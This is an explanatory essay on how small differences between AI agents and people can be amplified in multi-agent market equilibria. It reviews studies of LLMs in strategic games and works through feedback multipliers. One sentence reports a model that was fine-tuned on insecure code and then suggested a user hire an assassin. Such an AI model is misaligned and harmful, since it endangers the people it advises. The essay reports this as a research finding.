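# How small differences between AI and human behaviour can grow in multi-agent equilibria, and why few benchmarks test for it

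## The claim and the concepts it rests on

An AI agent is a software system that takes a general instruction, works out a plan and carries it out with little human supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Economists built their models of markets to describe people, and they now want to know whether those models will still be accurate once software does much of the buying, selling and negotiating. It is fairly easy to put an agent in one person's place and compare their choices, but harder to work out what the comparison implies for a market, because everyone in a market reacts to everyone else.

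In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Andrew Koh of MIT claim that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour "can be magnified in equilibrium". They add that hardly any tests yet measure how well AI agents perform when several of them interact, citing a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. They wrote the text as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a handbook from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. Both sentences are the same in the draft of 6 September 2025 and the version of 16 December 2025.

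Hadfield and Koh make the multi-agent claim as one of several reasons against keeping existing economic models and simply relabelling some of the humans in them as AI agents. That approach might seem reasonable because several experiments had found LLMs choosing much as a textbook economic agent would, weighing each outcome by its probability, and sometimes showing human-like biases where they strayed from the textbook. Their first reason is that the evidence is thin. Researchers dispute whether LLMs have stable preferences. The September draft adds that little work exists on whether LLMs have stable beliefs, and that GPT-4 Turbo, the top model of 2024, did only 33% better than guessing on a test of strategic economic reasoning. The December text omits that score, which by then described an old model. The September draft gives four reasons and the December text three, because the later version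 treats fast technical progress as part of the point about thin evidence. The multi-agent claim comes next, and the last reason is that nobody can be sure what an LLM is optimising. For example, researchers who fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to write insecure code found that it also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

At that point in the chapter, the only support for magnification is the remark that multi-agent systems are complex and differ from single-agent ones. The chapter gives no derivation or estimate there, and the word "can" makes the claim one about what is possible. Later passages are more specific, for instance about the conditions under which AI shoppers' errors would leave prices undistorted. Kevin Bryan, the economist who discussed the chapter for the handbook, addressed a related problem in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025). He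 ranked five obstacles to deploying an agent from easiest to hardest, and put third whether the agent can still do its job "in equilibrium", when it meets other agents and people. Hadfield and Koh's claim is instead about the gap between what a population of agents produces and what people would have produced, which could grow even if an agent succeeded at its task.

### A pricing game

Two firms sell the same good. Each picks a high or a low price without seeing the other's choice. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, gives their profits in dollars as follows, with firm 1's profit first:

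| | Firm 2 charges High | Firm 2 charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges High** | 1,000 and 1,000 | −200 and 1,200 |
| **Firm 1 charges Low** | 1,200 and −200 | 600 and 600 |

Either firm could hand the decision to an LLM agent, meaning a large language model that repeatedly chooses actions in an environment, usually a game or a market. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues turned a payoff table like this one into written rules and asked the model to choose an option in each of ten rounds. Each prompt included the rules and a record of both players' earlier choices and scores. They labelled the options with neutral letters so that a word like "cooperate" would not give the model a hint.

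A best response is the action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. If firm 2 charges High, firm 1 earns 1,200 from Low and 1,000 from High. If firm 2 charges Low, firm 1 earns 600 from Low and loses 200 from High. Low is the best response either way, though in most games the best response changes with what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. This game has only one, with both firms charging Low, even though both would earn more if both charged High.

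A steady state is an outcome that repeats once the agents have reached it, whether or not each of them is choosing optimally. Osborne explains that a Nash equilibrium corresponds to a steady state among experienced players because nobody has a reason to change their action. But a steady state need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each firm uses a pricing program that tried Low a few times at the start, happened to do badly, and never tried it again. Both programs now charge High for good. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the game in the table, because either firm could earn 200 more by cutting its price while the other kept its price high. Hadfield and Koh mention research that points to a "learning trap" of roughly this kind in pricing algorithms. However, when the same two firms meet day after day, a high price may be a best response if the rival would punish a cut. An observer who sees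 only the high prices cannot tell whether the programs are caught in a learning trap or are keeping prices high to avoid punishment.

If people and AI agents had the same payoffs and always played their best response, they would choose alike against any given opponent, ties aside, and there would be no difference for the equilibrium to magnify. A difference therefore arises only if the AI agent has different goals from the person, or if at least one of them is not optimising. People do depart from the selfish optimum. Osborne reports an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with the same structure as the pricing game. Subjects played twenty rounds against changing opponents, and 78% chose the equilibrium action in the last ten. About a fifth did not, whether from inexperience or because they cared about more than their own winnings. An AI agent that always played the Nash equilibrium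 would differ from this group of people, and a study that measured only the agent's distance from the Nash equilibrium would miss the difference.

### The behavioural gap and the amplification factor

Hadfield and Koh do not define "slight" or "magnified", so the claim needs a measure for each. The behavioural gap is the difference between an AI agent's choice and a person's in the same situation, with the other players' behaviour held fixed. The amplification factor is the difference in group outcome between AI and human populations, divided by the behavioural gap. Interaction has enlarged the difference if the factor is above one and shrunk it if the factor is below one. To interpret the factor this way, both differences must use the same units, such as the share of high prices.

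Suppose, for illustration, that people who play the pricing game repeatedly reciprocate instead of calculating best responses. A person charges High 20% of the time against a rival that never does, and this share rises by one percentage point for every two-point rise in the rival's share. The AI agent reciprocates in the same way but starts from 30%.

| Setting | Person charges High | AI agent charges High | Difference |
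|---|---|---|---|
| Rival never charges High | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Rival charges High 40% of the time | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Each plays its own kind | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Person and AI agent play each other | 47% | 53% | 7 points |

When two people meet, each one's high prices encourage the other to price high, until the pair settles at 40%, which is 20 plus half of 40. Two AI agents settle at 60%, which is 30 plus half of 60. The 10-point gap between 20 and 30 has become a 20-point gap between 40 and 60, an amplification factor of two. Both pairs have reached a steady state, but neither is in a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

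The table also shows why researchers have to hold the other players' behaviour fixed when they measure the gap. Only the first two rows recover the 10 points by which the two kinds of player differ. Comparing people among people with AI agents among AI agents would give 20 points, because that figure already includes the feedback. Dividing the group difference by it would always give a factor of one, so the ratio could never show amplification. Observing a person and an AI agent playing each other would underestimate the gap at 7 points, because each pulls the other towards its own level.

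Economists had the same problem with human data long before LLMs. If one person's inclination to crime raises their neighbours', then crime figures for whole cities combine each person's own response to, say, a change in policing with the knock-on effects on others. In *The Social Multiplier*, Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002) divided the effect in group data by the effect in individual data and called the ratio the social multiplier. The amplification factor is closely related, but the change it covers is the replacement of people with AI agents rather than a change in policing or schooling. Their estimates for the effect of demographics on crime were 1.7 for counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the United States as a whole. Glaeser and colleagues were not sure they believed numbers that high, and they warned that similar people tend to live near one another, which can distort the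 ratio in either direction. Still, the estimates rose with the size of the group, which is a good reason to report group size with any amplification factor.

In a laboratory, the simplest way to hold the other players fixed is to program them. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used existing data on 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents. They then had four LLMs play the same 15 programs, under instructions based on the ones the people had read. Some of the programs track the player's habits and try to counter the next move, so their moves differ from game to game, but the rule that produces those moves stays fixed. The gap between people and LLMs varied with the opponent, whereas in the invented example above it is a single number, so a gap measured against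 one opponent may be quite wrong for another. Against the most complex of the programs that do not adapt to the player, both people and LLMs won about as often as they would by chance. Against the next two, three of the four LLMs did clearly better than people.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports how three older LLMs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that cooperated with a set probability, and finds the models more cooperative overall than people. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which people played other people, whose behaviour was not fixed, so the difference between the models and the humans is not a behavioural gap in the strict sense.

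### Three comparisons

Studies of AI agents in groups make at least three different comparisons, and readers (and sometimes researchers) slide between them.

One kind of comparison sets an all-human group beside an all-AI group under the same rules. In the pricing example, this is the change from 40% to 60%. The comparison bears directly on Hadfield and Koh's claim, but it gives only the numerator of the ratio. In a public goods game, for example, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that human contributions decayed while those of LLMs stayed flat or rose. This difference could mean that the models reacted less to other players' low contributions, or that they were more generous to begin with. Only a test with fixed partners could distinguish these explanations.

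Another comparison, which also tests the claim directly, starts with a human group and replaces some of its members with AI agents. This is closer to what happens in a real market, where firms adopt agents one at a time. When an agent replaces one of the two people in the pricing game, the average share of high prices rises from 40% to 50%. If nobody reacted, replacing one of the two players with one whose gap is 10 points would move the average by only 5 points, so the factor is again two. The remaining person now charges High 47% of the time instead of 40%, even though their way of playing hasn't changed. Real people may also change their way of playing once they know they face a machine, but the example leaves this out.

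The third compares a single AI agent with a group of copies of itself. In the example, the agent charges High 30% of the time against a rival that never does, and 60% of the time against its own copy. This large change matters because it means a developer cannot infer a group's behaviour from tests of one agent. But the comparison does not test the claim, because without human data it cannot show whether the difference between AI agents and people has grown. Groups of people also behave differently from people on their own, and the human share in the example also doubles. If people followed exactly the AI agent's rule, the agent's two figures would still be 30% and 60%, but the difference between AI agents and people would be zero in both settings.

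### Benchmarks and human baselines

The second half of Hadfield and Koh's claim is about measurement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines the usual kind of benchmark as a curated set of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of an LLM's performance. Benchmarks for agents use games or simulated tasks instead of questions, and score the agents by profits or success rates. Anyone can run the same benchmark on a new model and compare the scores.

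Such a score compares models with one another or with a maximum. It gives no information about people unless people have taken the test too. A human baseline is data from people who did the same task under the same rules. Benchmark designers mostly want one to show how hard the test is. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark reports human performance and explains how it was measured, including whether the people were average or expert. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test models with questions about images, a field far from markets but with many benchmarks to count. It found a human baseline in 49 of them, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the human participants. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that baselines must be more rigorous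 and transparent before anyone can meaningfully compare human and AI performance.

The baseline serves a different purpose for Hadfield and Koh's claim, which is about how AI agents differ from people rather than how difficult a task is. Their remark on benchmarks refers to measuring "performance", which is not quite the right thing to measure. In the pricing game, two AI agents that always charge High earn the largest joint profit and would top a ranking by earnings, while two that always charge Low would pass a test of equilibrium play. Neither score shows whether people would have done the same. To compute an amplification factor, a researcher needs two sets of human data, one from individuals facing fixed opponents and one from people playing one another.

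## How AI agents differ from people in strategic tasks

In the pricing example, the AI agent reacted to its rival exactly as a person would but started from a higher share of high prices. Real agents may instead differ in how they react. Suppose an agent and a person both charge High 20% of the time against a rival that never does. For every four percentage points the rival's share rises, the agent adds three to its own share and the person adds two. A test against the rival that never charges High would find no difference between them, yet two such agents playing each other settle at 80%, and two people at 40%. Agents can also match people on average but differ in spread, because people vary a lot from one another while copies of one model often all do the same thing. It therefore matters whether a measured gap is in the average choice, the spread between agents, or the response to what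 others have done.

### The guessing game

In a guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average, say two thirds. Two thirds of the average can't be more than about 67, so it makes no sense to name a higher number. If everybody sees this, it makes no sense to go above 45 either, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. People usually stop after a step or two. Someone who expects the others to average 50 names 33, and someone who expects them to name 33 names 22. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, students in groups of 15 to 18 averaged 27.05 when the fraction was one half and 36.73 when it was two thirds, and none of them chose 0.

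In *Strategizing with AI* (*Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, 2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave the same problem to five models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model 50 times, with no memory of earlier answers, and told it that it was an undergraduate playing with other undergraduates.

| Player | Average guess, one half | Average guess, two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 27.05 | 36.73 |
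| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 |

On average, every model chose a lower number than the students, by between 7 and 34 points. The comparison is fairly clean because the students were playing a first round and had not seen anyone else's number. The models may still have imagined different opponents than the students did. *BehaviorBench* (2026) deals with this by having models play against records of real human games. The prompts also mentioned no prize, whereas laboratory players usually compete for money (£3 in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025)).

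A guess can be too low to win. Nagel's students averaged 36.73, which makes the winning number about 24, so GPT-4o's 22 was close to a best response to them and Llama's 2.8 was far too low. The size of the gap also depends on which people the models are compared with. Audiences at game theory conferences averaged 18.98 in an 18-player version where the target was two thirds of the average. GPT-4o averaged 20.52 when the prompt placed it in such an audience, so it was slightly less sophisticated than the humans in that comparison.

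Alekseenko and colleagues also ran Llama models of five sizes. In the two-thirds game, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), averaged 53. The 70-billion model averaged 34 and the 405-billion model 18. The averages happen to pass the human figure somewhere around 70 billion parameters, so anyone who tested only that model would wrongly conclude that LLMs play this game much as people do.

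*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compares whole distributions of guesses instead of averages, and finds that guesses from Qwen 2.5, a family of small open models, vary less than people's. Human guesses form a large cluster between roughly 22 and 33 and a smaller one around 50 and above, because some people reason a step or two further than others. Each Qwen model put nearly all its guesses on one or two numbers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.44 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For the other models, a higher temperature mostly widened the range of guesses without creating a second type of player. Pooling agents of different sizes and settings had a larger effect, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

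An agent that uses a narrow range of strategies can do badly against varied opponents. In a Colonel Blotto game, players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and the best division depends on how the other players tend to divide theirs. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a Blotto tournament in which people beat LLMs, whose strategies were narrower and more stereotyped.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

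In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer next to nothing. But human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and an even split is the most common offer.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in the University of Chicago working paper *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave the proposer's role to six models. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and whether each side was a person or an AI, and ran each combination 50 times. Average offers were 7.5% for GPT-5 mini, 23% for Gemma 3, 33% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 44% for Llama 3.3, 62% for Mistral 7B and 68% for the small Llama 3.2. The models again differ from people in their average choice,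 but here some offer less than people do and others offer more. Offers in a market made up of GPT-5 mini agents would be much lower than in a human one, while proposers in a market of small Llama 3.2 agents would give most of the money away.

Llama 3.3 looks the most human of the six models only because its average offer, 44%, combines offers that were far too high with offers that were far too low. With $10 at stake, it offered about 92% when playing for itself against another AI and about 20% when advising a person. Most models gave almost the same answer each time they received the same prompt, so Araujo and Uhlig ran 50 repetitions instead of the 100 they had planned.

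Responders show a similar range. GPT-5 mini would accept anything above 0.2% of the sum, while Mistral's minimum was 47%. Teo (2026) notes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that people often reject offers below about 30%. The human figures for both roles come from earlier experiments with different stakes and instructions, so a gap of a few percentage points between models and people means little, but a gap of 30 points is harder to attribute to those differences in setup.

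### Responses to past moves

The rock-paper-scissors data show how agents react to experience, which the guessing game and the ultimatum game can't show because each was played only once. Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find out why three of their four LLMs had outplayed people. In this system, an LLM writes short programs, checks how well each one predicts a player's next move, and keeps revising the best. For people and for each model, they then picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

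The program for people counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep these three counts separately for each possible previous move, nine in all, and the program for GPT 5.1 keeps 27. If an opponent usually plays paper after rock, scissors after paper and rock after scissors, it plays all three equally often overall, so the Gemini programs can predict its moves better than chance but the program for people can't.

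This gap is in how players respond to others' past moves, and it narrows with time. The three stronger models found the patterns sooner, but people eventually won at a similar rate. The programs are hypotheses that fit the data and may not match how the players actually think, and the human program describes an average person. Still, the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' play almost as well as that of the model they were fitted to, while the human program predicted all three less well. Models from rival companies may therefore behave more like each other than like people.

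Earlier models adapted badly to other players. Akata and colleagues, who mostly studied GPT-4, found that in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected for the rest of the game after a single defection by its opponent, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round. They also tested it on the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the options, it chose its own favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time. It could predict the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, but acted on its predictions only when the prompt asked for one before each choice.

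These results are a weaker comparison with people than they seem, because no human group did quite the same task as GPT-4. The turn-taking pattern comes from earlier research, and the 195 people Akata and colleagues recruited played against GPT-4, not against the programs GPT-4 had faced.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* includes a public goods game test in which the other players' contributions are fixed. Each model was told the others' average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked for its own. The model with 32 billion parameters gave 0.47 to 0.70 extra tokens for each extra token from the others, depending on temperature. The figure is 0.5 to 0.7 among people who match others' contributions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 0.12 to 0.23.

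The largest model's reaction to a stated average was about as strong as a person's. But over ten rounds of play, contributions by models of that size rose by 0.15 tokens a round, averaged over all settings, while people's fell by 0.91. The paper attributes this to the models not revising their expectations as the game goes on. The gap could also come from greater variation among people rather than a difference in learning. The range of 0.5 to 0.7 covers only people who match others, but human groups also contain people who give little whatever happens, which leads the others to give less. A group of identical models has no such members.

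### Herding by professionals and by models

Financial markets are a more realistic case of the same thing, since earlier trades carry information. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, whose subjects were finance professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and, once news arrives, is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees all earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, the trader states what they would do for each possible signal. Herding means making the same trade as most earlier traders, whatever the signal.

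In one version, everyone knows that news has arrived, so the price already reflects earlier trades and traders always do best to follow their own signal. In the other, news arrives only 15% of the time, and the market maker who sets the price does not know whether it has. The market maker therefore adjusts the price too cautiously, and joining the herd is sometimes more profitable. The AI column shows the average for four models from 2024 and 2025.

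| Share of decisions | Professionals, news certain | AI, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the market | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Did not trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

The AI models herded less than the professionals, who did not herd much either. The bigger difference is that people often did not trade or reacted to only one of the signals, while the models nearly always traded on both, at least when news was uncertain. The models also varied widely around their average. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 37% of the time, less often than the professionals.

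When news was uncertain, herding would have been profitable in about 37% of the AI decisions, but the models never herded. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't herd because it barely responded to others' past trades. After a run of purchases had pushed the price to 62, it used its signal alone and valued the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. With the earlier trades taken into account, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was right with either signal.

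### Which gaps are slight

Hadfield and Koh's claim is about slight differences, but most of the differences described in this section are not slight, and there is no accepted scale for ranking them. Teo tabulated fifteen comparisons of LLMs and people in strategic games and found a fairly consistent direction, with LLMs usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. But the studies' abstracts rarely gave the size of the difference in a usable form.

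A few of the gaps between AI agents and people are small. GPT-4o was 1.5 points away from game theory audiences on a 100-point scale. The herding rates differ by five or six percentage points. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game, compared with a human average of 40%. In rock-paper-scissors, the difference in win rates between people and the stronger models was small by the end, though not at the start.

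None of these agents is human-like in general. The Anthropic models that make ordinary ultimatum offers cooperate far more than people do in other games. The models that herd about as often as professionals differ enormously from them in how often they follow their own signal. A small gap on one measure in one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in the market where someone deploys the agent.

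### Stability across prompts and model generations

Small gaps are also the hardest to measure, because rewording the prompt can change a model's choice by more than the gap. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the guessing game with synonyms but kept the same rules, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds version rose from 22 to 34. This cut its gap with Nagel's students from 14 points to 3. Claude Sonnet 4's average rose only from 16 to 17. All five models still averaged below the students with the synonyms, and also when the researchers presented the game as a television show, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

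Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found the same kind of fragility in the opinions that LLMs express. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these small format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. They also revisited an earlier study in which models had to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Its main findings did not hold when models could also answer that they were indifferent.

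Those were surveys and hiring decisions, without opponents or payoffs, but the herding experiment suggests that such effects also occur in games with clear rules. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signal 98.5% of the time. With the colours swapped, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good. Asking for optimal decisions had an even larger effect on herding, raising it from 0% to 47%, nearly eight times the professionals' rate. Whether AI herds less than people therefore depends on the prompt, and a trading firm would probably use one closer to the request for optimal decisions.

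The language of the prompt also affects how models play. In repeated games, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports more unconditional defection with Arabic prompts and more cooperation with French and Chinese ones, with a similar ordering across several models. Some behaviour is more stable, though. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving under nearly all the changes of labels, order and currency that Akata and colleagues tried. Human players also react to framing, so a fair test would give people and models the same new wording and check whether the gap between them persists. The studies here changed the wording only for the models.

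Changes between model generations are larger still. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once, but this is only a rough reference point because the models played repeated games, against one another and against fixed strategies. Comparisons between the models are more reliable. Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 mini and 6% with GPT-5 mini, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3. A firm that upgraded from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini and kept the same prompt would have replaced an agent more cooperative than the human reference figure with one far less cooperative.

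The newest models in Affonso's sample, from early 2026, differ from people in when they cooperate as well as how much. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, people's cooperation declines gradually, to between 10 and 20% in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and then never in round ten, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time over the whole game, closer to the human average than the other two models, but that average doesn't show whether its cooperation fades gradually or stops all at once.

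## When agents' choices reinforce or offset one another

Whether a gap between AI and human behaviour grows or shrinks in a market depends on how other participants react to it. Suppose a few sellers start charging slightly more. If their rivals respond by raising prices too, the whole market becomes more expensive, and the first sellers may then raise theirs again. If the rivals have reason to lower their prices instead, they offset part of the change.

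*Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) defines strategic complements and substitutes by the marginal payoff, which is what an agent gains by raising its action slightly. Actions are complements if a rise in everyone else's actions increases that gain, and substitutes if it reduces the gain. Prices are often complements, because a shop loses fewer customers by charging more if the shop next door has done the same. Quantities are often substitutes, because when other farmers plant more wheat, the price falls and planting more becomes less worthwhile. Others' responses tend to reinforce a change when actions are complements and offset it when they are substitutes, so the same small difference between AI and human behaviour could be disruptive in one market and harmless in another.

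### The multiplier

The feedback slope, λ, is how far an agent's best response moves when the average action rises by one unit. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Suppose every agent in a large population follows this rule:

action = c + λ × (average action) + δ

Here c is a constant, and δ is zero for a person and equal to the behavioural gap for an AI agent. If everyone follows the same rule, everyone takes the same action, so that action is also the average. In a steady state, the average therefore equals c + λ × (average) + δ. Solving for the average gives (c + δ)/(1 − λ) for AI agents and c/(1 − λ) for people. The difference is δ/(1 − λ), so the amplification factor is 1/(1 − λ).

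Following the change round by round gives the same result. At first everyone moves by δ. They then react to the new average by moving another λδ, react to that change by moving λ²δ, and so on. For any λ between −1 and 1, these steps add up to δ/(1 − λ). In the earlier pricing game, each player raised its share of high prices by one point for every two-point rise in its rival's share, so λ was 0.5 and a 10-point gap grew to 20 points.

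Cooper and John derive the multiplier for a much wider class of games by changing one agent's payoffs and adding up everyone's responses. The total change is 1/(1 − λ) times that agent's initial response. This explains why replacing one of the two people in the pricing game moved the average by 10 points, instead of the 5 it would have moved without reactions.

When all agents share the same gap, reinforcement can amplify it more than offsetting can shrink it. The gap is multiplied by 2 at a slope λ of 0.5, by 10 at 0.9 and by 20 at 0.95, and this factor grows without limit as λ approaches one. Under substitutes, where λ is negative, the factor never falls below one half as long as λ is above −1. If λ is below −1, agents who react to the previous round overshoot by more each time and the market doesn't settle. If λ is one or more, several equilibria are possible and the formula no longer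 applies.

When amplification is large, a small error in the estimated slope therefore causes a large error in the prediction. A researcher who estimates the slope at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will underestimate the effect by half. If the crime multipliers that Glaeser and colleagues estimated came entirely from this kind of feedback, the county figure of 1.7 would imply a slope of 0.41 and the national figure of 8.2 a slope of 0.88. Roughly doubling the slope would then increase the multiplier almost fivefold.

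AI agents may also react more or less strongly than people do, as in the earlier example where the agent added three points for every four of its rival's and the person added two. The gap is then measured at the point where people settle, which was 40%. Facing a rival at 40%, the AI agent would charge High 20 + 30 = 50% of the time, a gap of 10 points. Once AI agents have replaced everyone, all reactions follow their slope of 0.75, which gives a multiplier of 4. The shift is therefore 40 points, from 40% to 80%.

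The slopes measured in the public goods game give a rough idea of realistic values. If groups of copies kept reacting that strongly every round, a small constant gap would grow by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.3 for the largest Qwen model and 1.1 to 1.3 for the smallest. The smallest model reacts less like people do than the largest, but a group of its copies would magnify the same gap less.

### Two markets that differ only in the sign of the feedback

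A laboratory experiment by Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, shows how much the sign of the slope matters. Six people repeatedly forecast the next price of a good, and they earned more the closer they came. Their average forecast then determined the price, apart from a little random noise. The feedback was positive in some markets and negative in others:

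- positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)
- negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

The positive rule represents a market for a financial asset. Traders who expect a higher price buy more, which pushes the price up. The negative rule represents a market for a good that producers can't store, such as a perishable crop. Producers who expect a higher price make more, which pushes the price down. Forecasts are complements under the positive rule, because a forecaster who wants to be accurate should predict a higher price when the others do. They are substitutes under the negative rule, because the forecaster should then predict a lower one.

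Both markets have a steady state of 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, both rules give a price of 20/21 × 63 = 60. Now suppose everyone always forecasts one unit above the price, p. In the positive market, the steady price must satisfy p = 20/21 × (p + 4), so it is 80. In the negative market, it must satisfy p = 20/21 × (122 − p), so it is about 59.5.

| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
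|---|---|---|
| Feedback slope | 20/21 | −20/21 |
| Steady price, accurate forecasts | 60 | 60 |
| Steady price, forecasts always 1 too high | 80 | 59.5 |
| Average forecast in that case | 81 | 60.5 |
| Shift in the average forecast | 21 | 0.5 |

An error of one unit has shifted the average forecast by 21 units in one market and by half a unit in the other.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that nobody ever corrects the error. At the steady state in the positive market, every agent forecasts 81, sees a price of 80, and forecasts 81 again. An agent that checked its record would soon notice that its forecasts were always one unit too high. The error would also take time to have its full effect. If each agent forecasts the last price plus one, starting from a price of 60, the price is about 68 after ten rounds and 78 after fifty.

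However, correcting the error doesn't undo its effect right away. If the agents stop adding one but still expect the last price to continue, the price moves back towards 60 by only a twenty-first of the remaining distance each round, so about half the distance is still there after 14 rounds. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) reran the experiment with LLM agents in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* They explain that this slowness is deliberate, because a slope just under one lets the price settle eventually but leaves enough time to watch how expectations develop.

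Heemeijer and colleagues ran thirteen markets of fifty rounds with 78 participants, who did not know the equations. In the six markets with negative feedback, the price swung widely at first but in most cases settled near 60 well before the tenth round. In the seven with positive feedback, participants' forecasts came close to one another, usually after a single round, but the price drifted slowly above and below 60 and in a couple of groups showed little sign of settling. One participant's stray forecast could pull other people's forecasts along and make the swings larger in a market with positive feedback, but it barely disturbed a market with negative feedback.

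People's errors in the positive markets changed direction as the price rose and fell, so they did not accumulate as a constant bias would, and the price did not climb steadily to 80. The errors behind those swings could still be small. Under the price rule, leaving out the noise, the average forecast in a positive market exceeds the price by a twentieth of the price's distance above 60. An average error of half a unit is therefore enough to hold the price at 70, and such an error costs a forecaster very little.

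### When only some agents are different

Firms won't all adopt AI agents on the same day, so the effect of a minority matters too. Suppose a share α of a large population always acts δ above the old equilibrium, whatever happens, and everyone else plays a best response. Call the resulting shift in the average s. The others each move by λs, so the average moves by αδ from the minority and (1 − α)λs from the rest. Setting the sum equal to s and solving gives:

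s = αδ / (1 − λ(1 − α))

Without feedback, a 10% minority would shift the average by 10% of δ. With the forecasting market's positive slope of 20/21, it shifts the average by 70% of δ, and with the negative slope, by about 5%.

Suppose a minority of agents sticks to a fixed action, like a seller that always charges $105 in a market where everyone else had charged $100. If the slope λ of the other sellers' response is below one, they follow only part of the way, so the average can't rise by more than $5. But a seller that responds to the market price as the others do and then adds $5 will raise its price again each time the others follow it up. If a share α of agents has such an offset δ in its response rule, the average shifts by αδ/(1 − λ), which can be much larger than δ.

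The table gives the shift in the average for δ = 1, using the slopes from the two forecasting markets.

| Share of different agents | Fixed action, λ = 20/21 | Offset in response, λ = 20/21 | Fixed action, λ = −20/21 | Offset in response, λ = −20/21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 10.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 1 | 21 | 1 | 0.51 |

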